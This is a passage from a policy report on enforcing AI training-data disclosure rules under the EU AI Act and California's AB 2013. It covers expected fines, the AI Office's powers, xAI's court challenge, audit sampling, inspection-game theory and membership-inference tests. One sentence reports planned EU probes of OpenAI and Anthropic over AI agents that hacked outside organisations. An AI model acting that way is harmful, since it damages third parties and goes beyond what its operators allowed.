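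Suppose the larger developer expects a full list of crawled domains to cost it €40 million in extra lawsuits and settlements. Leaving L aside, it will publish the list only if the expected fine is more than €40 million.

| Legal maximum | Chance of a fine | Fine imposed | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of turnover | 1% | €900 million | €9 million |
| 6% of turnover | 1% | €1.8 billion | €18 million |
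| 3% of turnover | 10% | €900 million | €90 million |
| 3% of turnover | 10% | €90 million | €9 million |

Doubling either the chance of a fine or its size doubles the product in the formula, but the chance matters more in practice because it can increase more. Legislators might double the maximum fine, which is already high, but the AI Office could raise the chance tenfold by fining a few developers. The maximum is also a poor guide to what a company would actually pay, as the last row of the table illustrates.

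A much smaller risk of a fine justifies publishing a vague summary. If the summary costs the same developer €50,000 in staff and legal time, a one-in-18,000 chance of the maximum fine is enough. The formula therefore predicts that large developers will publish summaries and leave out the domains, as most of them have done.

### The AI Office's powers

According to an official FAQ described by WSGR Data Advisor, the blog of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". These are informal, private conversations with a developer about how it is meeting its duties. The Office said they would continue after August 2026 and might intensify. If they don't resolve its concerns, it can use its formal powers.

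The summary for Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier in the report, lacks a domain list and contains a false statement that the developer did not train on customers' chats. If informal talks about Heron failed, the AI Office could take the following steps.

1. **Request for information.** The Office asks for documents, such as Heron's confidential technical file and its crawling records. Refusing is punishable in itself, as Stan reported, and so is giving inaccurate information. If Heron's developer repeated its false answer about customers' chats, it would risk a fine for the reply as well as for the summary.
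2. **Model evaluation.** The Office obtains access to the model and tests it. This power suits safety questions better than documentation, because testing a finished model can't produce a ranked list of the sites it learned from.
3. **Corrective measures.** The Office requires the developer to put the fault right. For Heron, that would mean publishing the 40,000 domains and correcting the false tick.
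4. **Fine.** The Commission can impose up to the maximum described above.
5. **Restriction, withdrawal or recall.** In serious cases the Office can ask the developer to limit the model's availability or take it off the EU market.

The Commission is unlikely to withdraw a popular model over a missing list, because every European business that had built on the model would lose it. A recall would also achieve little if the developer had released the model's weights, since people would keep the copies they had already downloaded.

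The powers apply wherever a company has its headquarters. But it would be difficult to collect a fine from a firm with no staff or assets in Europe, which may be one reason the AI Office expects developers to have appointed a representative, as Mätzler notes.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its formal requests on 24 August 2026 under the heading "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them more complicated than the heading suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties.

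Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the letters went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia and covered security and training methods as well as the copyright rules Euractiv had described.

The Commission said it had contacted developers that lacked a summary or had ignored informal questions, but it wrote to 30-odd companies, more than outside researchers can identify as late. Even in December, the AI Accountability Lab's list of missing summaries named only 13 developers. Some recipients have probably published summaries since August, and the Commission may know of models that the lab has missed. The Commission may also have written to some companies mainly about safety.

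By 6 December 2026, the Commission had apparently announced no fine, order or formal investigation over a training summary. The only visible sign that the letters worked is that DeepSeek and Tencent later published summaries. Separately, the Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026).

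Three and a half months without a public result is not yet evidence that the Commission is neglecting enforcement, since the FDA took about nine months to move from a private warning to a public notice in its quickest cases. A better test will be whether the Commission has acted by the summer of 2027 against any developer that still has no summary.

Staffing could limit what the AI Office does. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. That leaves about 100 people for its other work, and it is unclear how many of them read training summaries. Five people could probably read the documents of 30 companies, but defending a fine in court against one of those companies might occupy all five for years.

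The outside experts the Commission has recruited are also strongest on safety. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who specialises in the safety, verification and control of AI systems.

The same announcement introduced three ways to report a company. People who work with a developer can use a whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a general-purpose model have a channel for complaints about its developer. The third, a complaint tool, is open to everyone, but the Commission described it as covering providers of AI *systems* that the Office supervises. Newspapers are among those with the most interest in the summaries, but one that wanted to complain about a missing domain list would have to present its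 complaint as being about a product such as a chatbot, or write to the Office some other way.

### The draft procedural rules

In October the Commission published draft rules for some of its AI investigations. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, explains that the Commission would have five years to impose a fine. Any of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a total of ten years. If a breach ended in March 2027 and the Commission took such a step in February 2032, it could impose a fine until February 2037.

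The rules apply to AI systems built into very large platforms and to systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. They do not cover model documentation itself, so they do not apply to a missing training summary. But they show that the Commission expects cases to have long deadlines and companies to see sensitive evidence only through outside advisers. Consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

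For those systems, the AI Office can also impose periodic penalties, which grow until a company complies. Wilson Sonsini's list of the Office's powers over models includes no such penalty. A single fine gives a developer that has decided to delay compliance less reason to hurry than a growing penalty would.

### California's borrowed penalty

AB 2013 sets no penalty, and Parker notes that it also has no compliance mechanism and no protection for trade secrets. Legislators knew this when they considered the bill. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013* (2024), staff expected enforcement under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to act against any unlawful business practice and so would cover a company that breaks AB 2013 in the course of business.

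The California Attorney General's Office lists the remedies as an injunction (a court order to comply) and a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. How much this deters developers depends on what a court counts as one violation. If a missing page is a single violation, the maximum penalty is $2,500, which is small even for a start-up. If each of the twelve missing items counts, the maximum is $30,000. If each Californian who used the system without the disclosure counts, a developer with a million users in the state could owe up to $2.5 billion. No court appears to have decided this for AB 2013, so a developer's lawyers can't rule out the larger numbers.

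State and local prosecutors can seek the penalty. A private person can sue only after suffering an actual injury and losing money or property, according to the 2007 text of the law on Justia, a legal reference site. Both are hard to show when the violation is a missing disclosure. A subscriber might argue that they would not have paid for a chatbot if they had known what it was trained on. An illustrator whose drawings the developer used would probably do better with a copyright claim. An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce still asked legislators to rule out private suits in the bill, but the committee's staff thought this was unnecessary.

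It is uncertain whether California has the capacity to enforce the law. Popular AI reported that the state's Justice Department asked for money to monitor and enforce the disclosure rule. A broader bill to build a team of AI specialists in the department stalled in committee in August 2025, according to CalMatters' legislative tracker. The department had expected that team to need 28 staff and about $7 million a year, according to a California Legislature analysis.

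Prosecutors would also have trouble defining an adequate disclosure. The original bill required a description of each dataset, but the committee proposed requiring only a "high-level summary" of the datasets. Its staff worried that competitors could combine the separate descriptions to work out exactly what data a developer had used. The change protects trade secrets but makes it harder to prove that a vague disclosure breaks the law.

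### xAI's challenge

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the first disclosures were due, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a case summary by a policy research group. The company argues that California is forcing it to speak about how it builds its chatbot Grok, in breach of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It also argues that the law is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property.

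The free speech claim depends on which test the court applies. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law is closely tailored to a compelling interest. Governments usually lose under that test. California says the summaries are factual information about a product and should face a more lenient test. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported that in July Attorney General Rob Bonta called the disclosures "classic commercial speech".

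In March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. Bernal treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech and applied a moderately strict test. His order criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" in its opening brief (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*).

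When the appeals court heard the case in November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until it does. The appeal will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief. If xAI wins, other developers will probably ask for it too.

California's best defence of AB 2013 may make the law harder to enforce later. The state's lawyers told the court that the law asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Because the state won on that basis, it would struggle to sue a developer for being too general. xAI has meanwhile met the law's minimum requirement by posting a California disclosure that names broad groups of data, while arguing that the requirement is unconstitutional.

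### Fines and the alternatives

Both laws rely on penalties imposed after a breach, but legislators could use other designs. The table gives a judgment of which levels of compliance each design could improve. The entries on publication and timing are based partly on the record of trial sponsors, and the others mainly on reasoning about what each design would allow someone to check.

| Design | Published | On time | Complete | Accurate |
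|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | Yes, once they seem likely | Partly | Only if regulators fine vague answers | Rarely |
| Public list of defaulters | A little | A little | Only if the list grades content | No |
| Filing before release | Yes | Yes | Yes, where a form can check the answer | No |
| Private suits | A little | No | Sometimes, by court order | Sometimes |
| Purchasing conditions | Yes, for companies that bid | By the contract date | If buyers read the document | Rarely |

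**Fines.** The prospect of fines seems to have made large Western developers publish summaries in mid-2026, but it wasn't enough to make them list the domains. A fine can be smaller than the expected cost of disclosure, as it probably is under New York's law on hiring tools. A large maximum fine can also lose its effect if the regulator never uses it. After several vague summaries go unpunished, developers will think a fine is less likely and take later warnings less seriously.

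**A public list of defaulters** is the cheapest design, and it works through L instead of the fine. The evidence for it, from STAT's and UAEM's publicity about trial sponsors, is modest.

An official European list would probably carry more weight than the AI Accountability Lab's, because a company's customers and investors would treat it as a regulator's finding. It would also need a reliable register of covered models, because wrongly naming a company whose existing summary covered the model would expose the Commission to complaints and perhaps to litigation. California considered a partial register in 2024 in a separate bill, AB 3204, which would have required organisations that train AI on personal information to register with the state's privacy agency and pay an annual fee.

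A list that shows only whether a summary exists can also encourage box-ticking, because a developer can get off it by posting an empty summary. Listing each missing field would fix that but cause more disputes about what the template requires.

A filing-before-release rule would bar developers from putting a model on the market until the regulator had received a complete summary. The nearest precedent is the link between reporting and drug approval, which appears to have raised reporting by roughly 20 percentage points. However, Axson and colleagues found that only 58% of newly approved products met every requirement on time, which is a reason not to expect full compliance.

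The check would not need many staff. Going by the lab's lists, about 112 models have needed a summary in the 16 months since the duty began, or seven a month. If an official spent two days on each summary, checking that every field had a real entry, the work would take 14 days a month, which is less than one full-time job. Two people could do it even if the true number of models were twice as high.

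Deciding which releases need a new filing is the harder problem. Developers update models constantly, and a rule that covered every update would delay security fixes along with new products. If the rule exempted updates, developers would have a reason to call a new model an update. A company could also release its weights from outside Europe without filing anything, and the requirement would then mostly burden the companies that already cooperate. Europe would also have to change the AI Act to adopt this design.

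**Private suits.** A court can order a company to hand over records that no public summary would contain, though getting them isn't always easy. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues, spread over 17 years, that it had used for training. A monthly magazine would publish about 200 issues in that time. In September 2026 the judge said the idea that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The claimants could challenge Meta's answer, which readers of a public summary can't do.

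But a claimant usually needs some evidence before a court will order anything, and the missing summary would often have provided it. Lack of evidence was part of the Hungarian publisher's difficulty in its case against Google. Even with proof, the publisher would have faced further obstacles. Szpunar also examined whether EU copyright law can apply to training outside the EU, and whether an exception for text and data mining permits the copying.

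Copyright suits also weaken deterrence, because the risk of being sued over disclosed training data increases C. The European Parliament has proposed that courts presume a developer used a work if it had not met its transparency duties. This would add the same risk to L, since a developer would then face lawsuits for staying silent as well as for disclosing. However, a minor omission in its form could cause a developer to lose to a publisher whose articles it had never used. Courts could limit that by applying the presumption only to omissions that bear on the claim, such as a missing domain list.

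**Purchasing conditions.** A government, hospital or large company could refuse to buy an AI service unless its developer had published a complete summary. The advantage is that p is close to one, because the buyer asks every bidder. Suppose public bodies in Europe spend €200 million a year with the large developer in the earlier example, and it keeps 30% of that as profit. Losing those contracts would cost it €60 million a year, more than the €40 million it expected the domain list to cost.

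Nobody seems to have tested whether purchasing conditions get AI developers to document training. The closest comparison is the NIH, which for years made little use of its power to withhold grants over unreported clinical trial results, probably in part because it wanted the research the grants paid for. A ministry that wants the best available model would be similarly tempted to waive its documentation requirement. Purchasing conditions also give governments no leverage over developers that sell mainly to consumers or give their models away.

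## Checking documents by audit and sampling

Fines and purchasing conditions work only if someone can tell a good training summary from a bad one. That means checking whether the summary exists, whether it is complete, and whether it is true. The first two checks take little enough work to do for every model. The third takes far more, so a regulator has to choose which summaries to audit.

### What each check costs

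The AI Accountability Lab, a small university team, has checked whether summaries exist by searching for them without help from the developers, covering 126 summaries and models. The AI Office could do this faster because it can ask each developer for a link.

A reader can check that a summary is complete by comparing it with the Commission's template, field by field. At the two days per document assumed earlier, checking 120 summaries would take one person a little over a year.

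To check that a summary is true, an auditor has to see the developer's data records and understand them well enough to notice what is missing. If each audit takes 30 working days, auditing all 120 summaries would occupy about 16 people for a year, and auditing 26 would occupy three or four of the AI Office's roughly 140 staff.

Auditors should check whether a document is complete before they check whether it is accurate, because a vague statement is almost impossible to prove false. An auditor can compare a list of 40,000 domains with the developer's crawler logs, but no record could contradict a statement that the data "may include" news sites. Most large developers currently describe their crawled data too vaguely to give an auditor much to test.

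### How many audits it takes to find a false summary

Suppose there are N summaries, of which D contain a false statement, and an auditor picks n of them at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one false summary is

1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The bottom of the fraction counts every sample the auditor could draw, and the top counts the samples that contain only true summaries, so the fraction is the chance of drawing no false summary. If one of five summaries is false and the auditor checks two, there are ten possible pairs. Six leave out the false summary, so the auditor has a 40% chance of drawing it.

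By December 2026, 112 models seem to have needed a summary. If there were 120 summaries and 12 were false, the first one drawn at random would be true with probability 108/120, the second with probability 107/119 if the first is true, and so on. Multiplying 26 such fractions gives a 0.045 chance that all 26 summaries are true, so 26 audits have a 95.5% chance of including at least one false summary. With 25 audits, the chance is just under 95%.

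This assumes that an audit always exposes a false statement. An auditor might miss one if the developer has deleted a log or the data passed through a system nobody mentioned. If each audit of a false summary has a 50% chance of exposing it, the auditor needs 53 audits instead of 26 for the same 95% chance of exposing one.

| False summaries among 120 | Chance that 26 audits find at least one, if audits miss nothing | Same, if audits miss half |
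|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 11% |
| 3 | 52% | 29% |
| 6 | 78% | 50% |
| 12 | 95% | 75% |

Random audits are better at finding common faults than rare ones. If Heron's developer were the only one that had lied, 26 audits would probably miss the lie.

### Finding a fault, measuring the share and deterring it

A sample large enough to find one false summary is usually too small to show how common false summaries are. Suppose an auditor checks 26 of 120 summaries and finds three false. Even if the audits missed nothing, the 95% confidence interval would run from 4 to 33 false summaries among the 120, or from 3% to 28%. To estimate a share of around 10% to within five percentage points, the auditor would need to check about 65.

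If 26 thorough audits found nothing false, the AI Office could be about 95% confident that fewer than 12 of the 120 summaries were false.

Deterrence depends on the chance that the auditor catches a particular liar, which is much lower than the chance that it catches at least one. With 26 audits, a given summary has a 22% chance of being selected. If audits miss half of all falsehoods, a developer that lies in its summary has an 11% chance of being caught.

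The large developer in the previous section expected that publishing a full list of crawled domains would cost it €40 million in lawsuits and settlements. Suppose it could avoid that cost by publishing a plausible but false list. If 26 audits gave an 11% chance of catching it, the developer would expect to lose money by lying only if the fine exceeded about €370 million. The legal maximum for this developer is €900 million, so 26 audits could deter it if the Commission were willing to impose a fine near the maximum. If the likely fine were €90 million, the Office would have to audit 107 of the 120 summaries to deter it.

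Developers with several summaries face more risk. A company with nine has about a 90% chance that the Office picks at least one. Since companies reuse text from one summary to the next, a single audit may also expose the same false statement in all nine.

### Choosing which summaries to audit

An inspector can choose at random, choose the cases that look riskiest, or respond to complaints.

The AI Office has so far focused on visible risks, such as missing summaries and unanswered letters. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the August questions about safety did not go to every developer, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. Focusing on visible risks is a sensible use of a small staff, but it would miss a developer that answers letters promptly and publishes a tidy but false summary.

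For the same reason, grades would be a poor way to choose which summaries to audit, since the Dublin graders don't test whether statements are true. According to *Development of a Quality Assessment Framework* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the questions about correctness are there so that graders can record a falsehood if one later comes to light. Until then, a developer that invents a domain list will outscore one that honestly leaves the field vague. An auditor who started with the lowest grades would mostly check summaries that contain little to disprove.

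Complaints can give a regulator information it lacks. An employee may know that Heron's developer trained on customers' chats, and a website owner may have server logs showing a crawler that the summary doesn't name. But people complain about companies they have heard of and faults they can see. A regulator that relies on complaints will seldom hear about a small developer's false statement, and it can't use the complaints to estimate how common false statements are. New York's experience with its hiring-tool law suggests that complaints may not even reach the right office.

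Random selection can catch false statements that nobody suspects. It also makes it harder for developers to guess whom the regulator will check. Game theorists call this problem an inspection game. They began to study it in the 1960s for arms control, where a few inspectors had to catch a state that could choose when to cheat. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) reviews this work.

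In the simplest model, a developer decides whether to lie and an inspector decides whether to audit. The developer tells the truth if it knows an audit is coming, which makes the audit a waste, and lies if it knows there won't be one. The inspector's best policy is therefore to audit at random, with a probability just high enough that the developer doesn't expect to gain by lying.

Suppose 120 developers like the one above each have one summary, the Commission always imposes the €900 million maximum, and audits miss half of all falsehoods. The required audit probability is then 40 / (0.5 × 900), or about 9%, so 11 random audits a year are enough to deter all 120 developers. If everyone could identify the 11 companies in advance, the audits would not deter the other 109, and the Office would have to audit all 120 to get the same effect. Real companies don't calculate this precisely, and their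 lawyers may refuse to lie however much the company would gain, but a regulator still loses much of its deterrence by being predictable.

The Office could get some of the benefits of both methods by using a weighted lottery. It might give 20 summaries with warning signs a 50% chance of selection and the other 100 a 16% chance. That would also average 26 audits a year, and no developer could be sure of avoiding one. The Office would have to give each audit in the low-risk group more weight when estimating the overall share of false summaries.

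### Evidence from tax and pollution inspections

Nobody has run a randomised trial of audits of AI documentation, but researchers have run them for taxes and pollution.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) reports an experiment on more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Evasion was close to zero for income that employers, banks or other third parties had also reported to the authority, but substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported. Past audits and threatening letters both made people declare more of the income that only they reported, but had no effect on how much they declared of the income that third parties also reported.

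Almost everything in a training summary is self-reported, which is a reason to expect some false statements and some benefit from audits. It also suggests developers will be most truthful about things outsiders can confirm, such as a crawler's name, and least truthful about what they did with their own users' data.

The evidence from pollution control is less favourable to random selection. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. Inspectors cited these plants more often, but the plants complied only slightly more. The researchers estimated that inspections of plants the regulator chose itself cut pollution three times as much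 as the same number of random inspections. When the regulator chose, it visited half the plants less than once a year and those it expected to be the dirtiest up to ten times a year.

In one study, a regulator had poor information about how much plants polluted, but it still found more extreme violators when it chose which plants to inspect than when they were picked at random. The AI Office has even less information for finding false summaries. It knows which summaries are vague, but it has no record of which developers tell the truth. It should therefore rely more on random audits at first, and shift towards targeted ones as the results show what false summaries have in common.

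A second Gujarat experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013), tested whether auditors report more truthfully when the plants they audit don't choose or pay them. Plants there had hired and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had others re-test a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the plants cut their pollution. If the EU ever allowed outside firms to certify training summaries, developers should not choose or pay those firms themselves. New York's hiring-tool law lets employers do both.

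### What an auditor could compare a summary with

Most fields in the European Commission's template correspond to records that a developer would normally have, and some to records that other people have.

| Statement in the summary | Developer's own records | Evidence that others hold |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it trained on users' data | Lists of the files used in training, and exports from the chat service | Testimony from staff |
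| Crawler names and dates | Crawler settings and logs | Websites' server logs |
| Top 10% of crawled domains | The index of crawled pages | Server logs from sites missing from the list |
| Whether it licensed data | Contracts and payments | The rightsholders' copies |
| Large public datasets | Download records, and sizes after filtering | The datasets themselves |
| Models that produced synthetic data | Scripts and usage bills | The other model's developer |
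| Size of the training data | Token counts | Little |
| Filters for illegal content | Filter code and logs of removed items | Little |

An auditor can also sample within a single document. To check Heron's domain list, the auditor could rank the domains in the crawl index by size, draw 200 at random from the top 40,000, and look each one up in the published list. If the developer had left out 5% of those 40,000 domains, the auditor would be almost certain to find an omission, and if it had left out 1%, the chance would be 87%.

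A developer's answer about whether it trained on customers' chats might take longer to check, because the chats could appear in the training files under a name such as "dialogue set 4". The auditor would have to trace each file back to its source. Separate records help because a developer that relabels a file may forget to change the export log that shows where it came from.

Auditors can also use court filings. Filings in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 US case about training on books, showed that Anthropic had bought and scanned printed books and had also downloaded pirated copies. An auditor could compare those facts with the company's summaries and ask which models they concern. The AI Accountability Lab noted that the summaries leave out the data sources at issue in such lawsuits. These omissions give an auditor questions to pursue, but they don't prove any summary false, because the template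 doesn't require developers to name most sources.

Searching the training data directly is the most reliable check. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues needed documents that the open language model OLMo 2 was not trained on. They searched all 13 components of its published training data, 8.3 tebibytes in total, for any run of at least 40 words that matched a candidate document, and removed 156 candidates. They could do this because the Allen Institute for AI, which built OLMo 2, publishes the data. Only the developer of a closed model can run such a search, unless a court or regulator requires it to give others access. The search would still miss heavily reworded text.

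### Testing the model itself

Researchers have also tried to tell from a finished model whether it trained on a given document, using tests called membership inference. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and it usually assigns slightly higher probabilities to a document's words after training on that document. But a document can also get high probabilities because it is simple or resembles others in the training data.

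Many earlier trials of these tests compared documents from before a model's training cutoff with documents from after it. The two groups differ in topic and style, so a test could score well without detecting training at all. Banaei and colleagues avoided this problem with a controlled experiment. They built 7,814 pairs of documents matched on source, length and difficulty. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, inserting one randomly chosen document from each pair. The comparison model came from OLMo 2's original run, which used the same data in the same order without the insertions.

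For documents that the model had seen once, the standard test gave a trained document a higher score than an untrained one 77% of the time when it used the original run as a reference. Guessing would give 50%. But when the threshold was set so that the test wrongly flagged only 1% of untrained documents, it caught just 3.8% of the trained ones. A refined version that also set a separate threshold for each kind of source caught 31%. Without any reference model, the tests did little better than guessing.

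At those rates, the test's results would be hard to use as evidence. Suppose a publisher ran the standard test on 1,000 articles, and a developer had trained on 100 of them. The test would correctly flag about four articles and wrongly flag nine.

Collections are much easier to detect, because small signals add up. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Repeated exposure also helped. The test began to catch most scientific papers once the model had seen them somewhere between four and eight times. The later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left 89% of the average effect in place.

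The result for collections depends on having a close reference model and comparable documents that the developer did not use. A reference that the researchers could get by repeating the published training recipe worked almost as well as the original run and needed 14 pairs. The last public version of the model from before the stage began needed 87. Outsiders have neither kind of reference for most commercial models, though a regulator might do better, since it could ask the developer for a version saved partway through training. Comparable unused documents are just as important. In the experiment, scientific papers that the researchers never inserted also became more predictable, because the model had trained on similar papers. This effect was larger than the effect of insertion.

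The experiment covers one small model and one stage of training, and the inserted documents were aligned in a way that favoured detection. Larger models might remember more or less of a document they have seen once. According to Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, the ruling on training in *Bartz* relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model. They conclude that membership tests are insufficient on their own for copyright audits, partly because the tests weaken when a developer trains on reworded text.

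*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes that publishers improve their odds of detecting training by hiding distinctive markers in documents before anyone crawls them, and later testing whether a model recognises the markers. In the best-described case, the test detected training on the marked text 73% of the time, with a 1% false alarm rate. These figures come from simulations, not from models trained on marked pages, and the method can't help with documents a developer has already collected.

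For a false tick like Heron's, tests on the model are best used to decide where to look. If they suggested that the model had been trained on a few hundred customers' chats, the AI Office would have grounds to ask for the export logs, which could settle the question.

### What the Commission says it will check

The Commission's notice says the AI Office may verify whether a developer has filled in the template correctly and ask for corrections. It also says the Office will supervise the duty without "a work-by-work assessment" and without checking whether a developer used specific content. Disputes about particular works are left to mediation and the courts.

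The Commission repeated the first half of this to the European Parliament in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), promising that the AI Office would "monitor and assess the conformity" of summaries with the template. A law firm's summary on Mondaq, *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, describes the limit more broadly, saying that the Commission will not carry out "content-level audits" but can act on complaints and on "qualified alerts", formal warnings from its scientific panel.

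The notice clearly rules out checking whether Heron trained on a particular novel, but it is less clear about checks on whole categories of data. It requires developers to report accurately, and a developer that ticks "no" after training on a year of customers' chats has filled in the template incorrectly. An auditor could establish that without examining any individual chat for copyright. Comparing a domain list with a crawl index also doesn't involve checking individual works. On this reading, the Office may audit every kind of statement in the table above, and it has the power to demand the records it would need.

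A developer's lawyers could argue more narrowly that "filled in correctly" means only that each field contains the right kind of answer. The Office would then check that summaries are complete and leave it to whistleblowers and lawsuits to expose false answers. The Commission has not said publicly which reading it prefers, or whether it plans to audit any summaries at random. It told Parliament that it would explore further ways to help rightsholders get the information they need to enforce their rights, which suggests that it doesn't expect the summaries to be enough.
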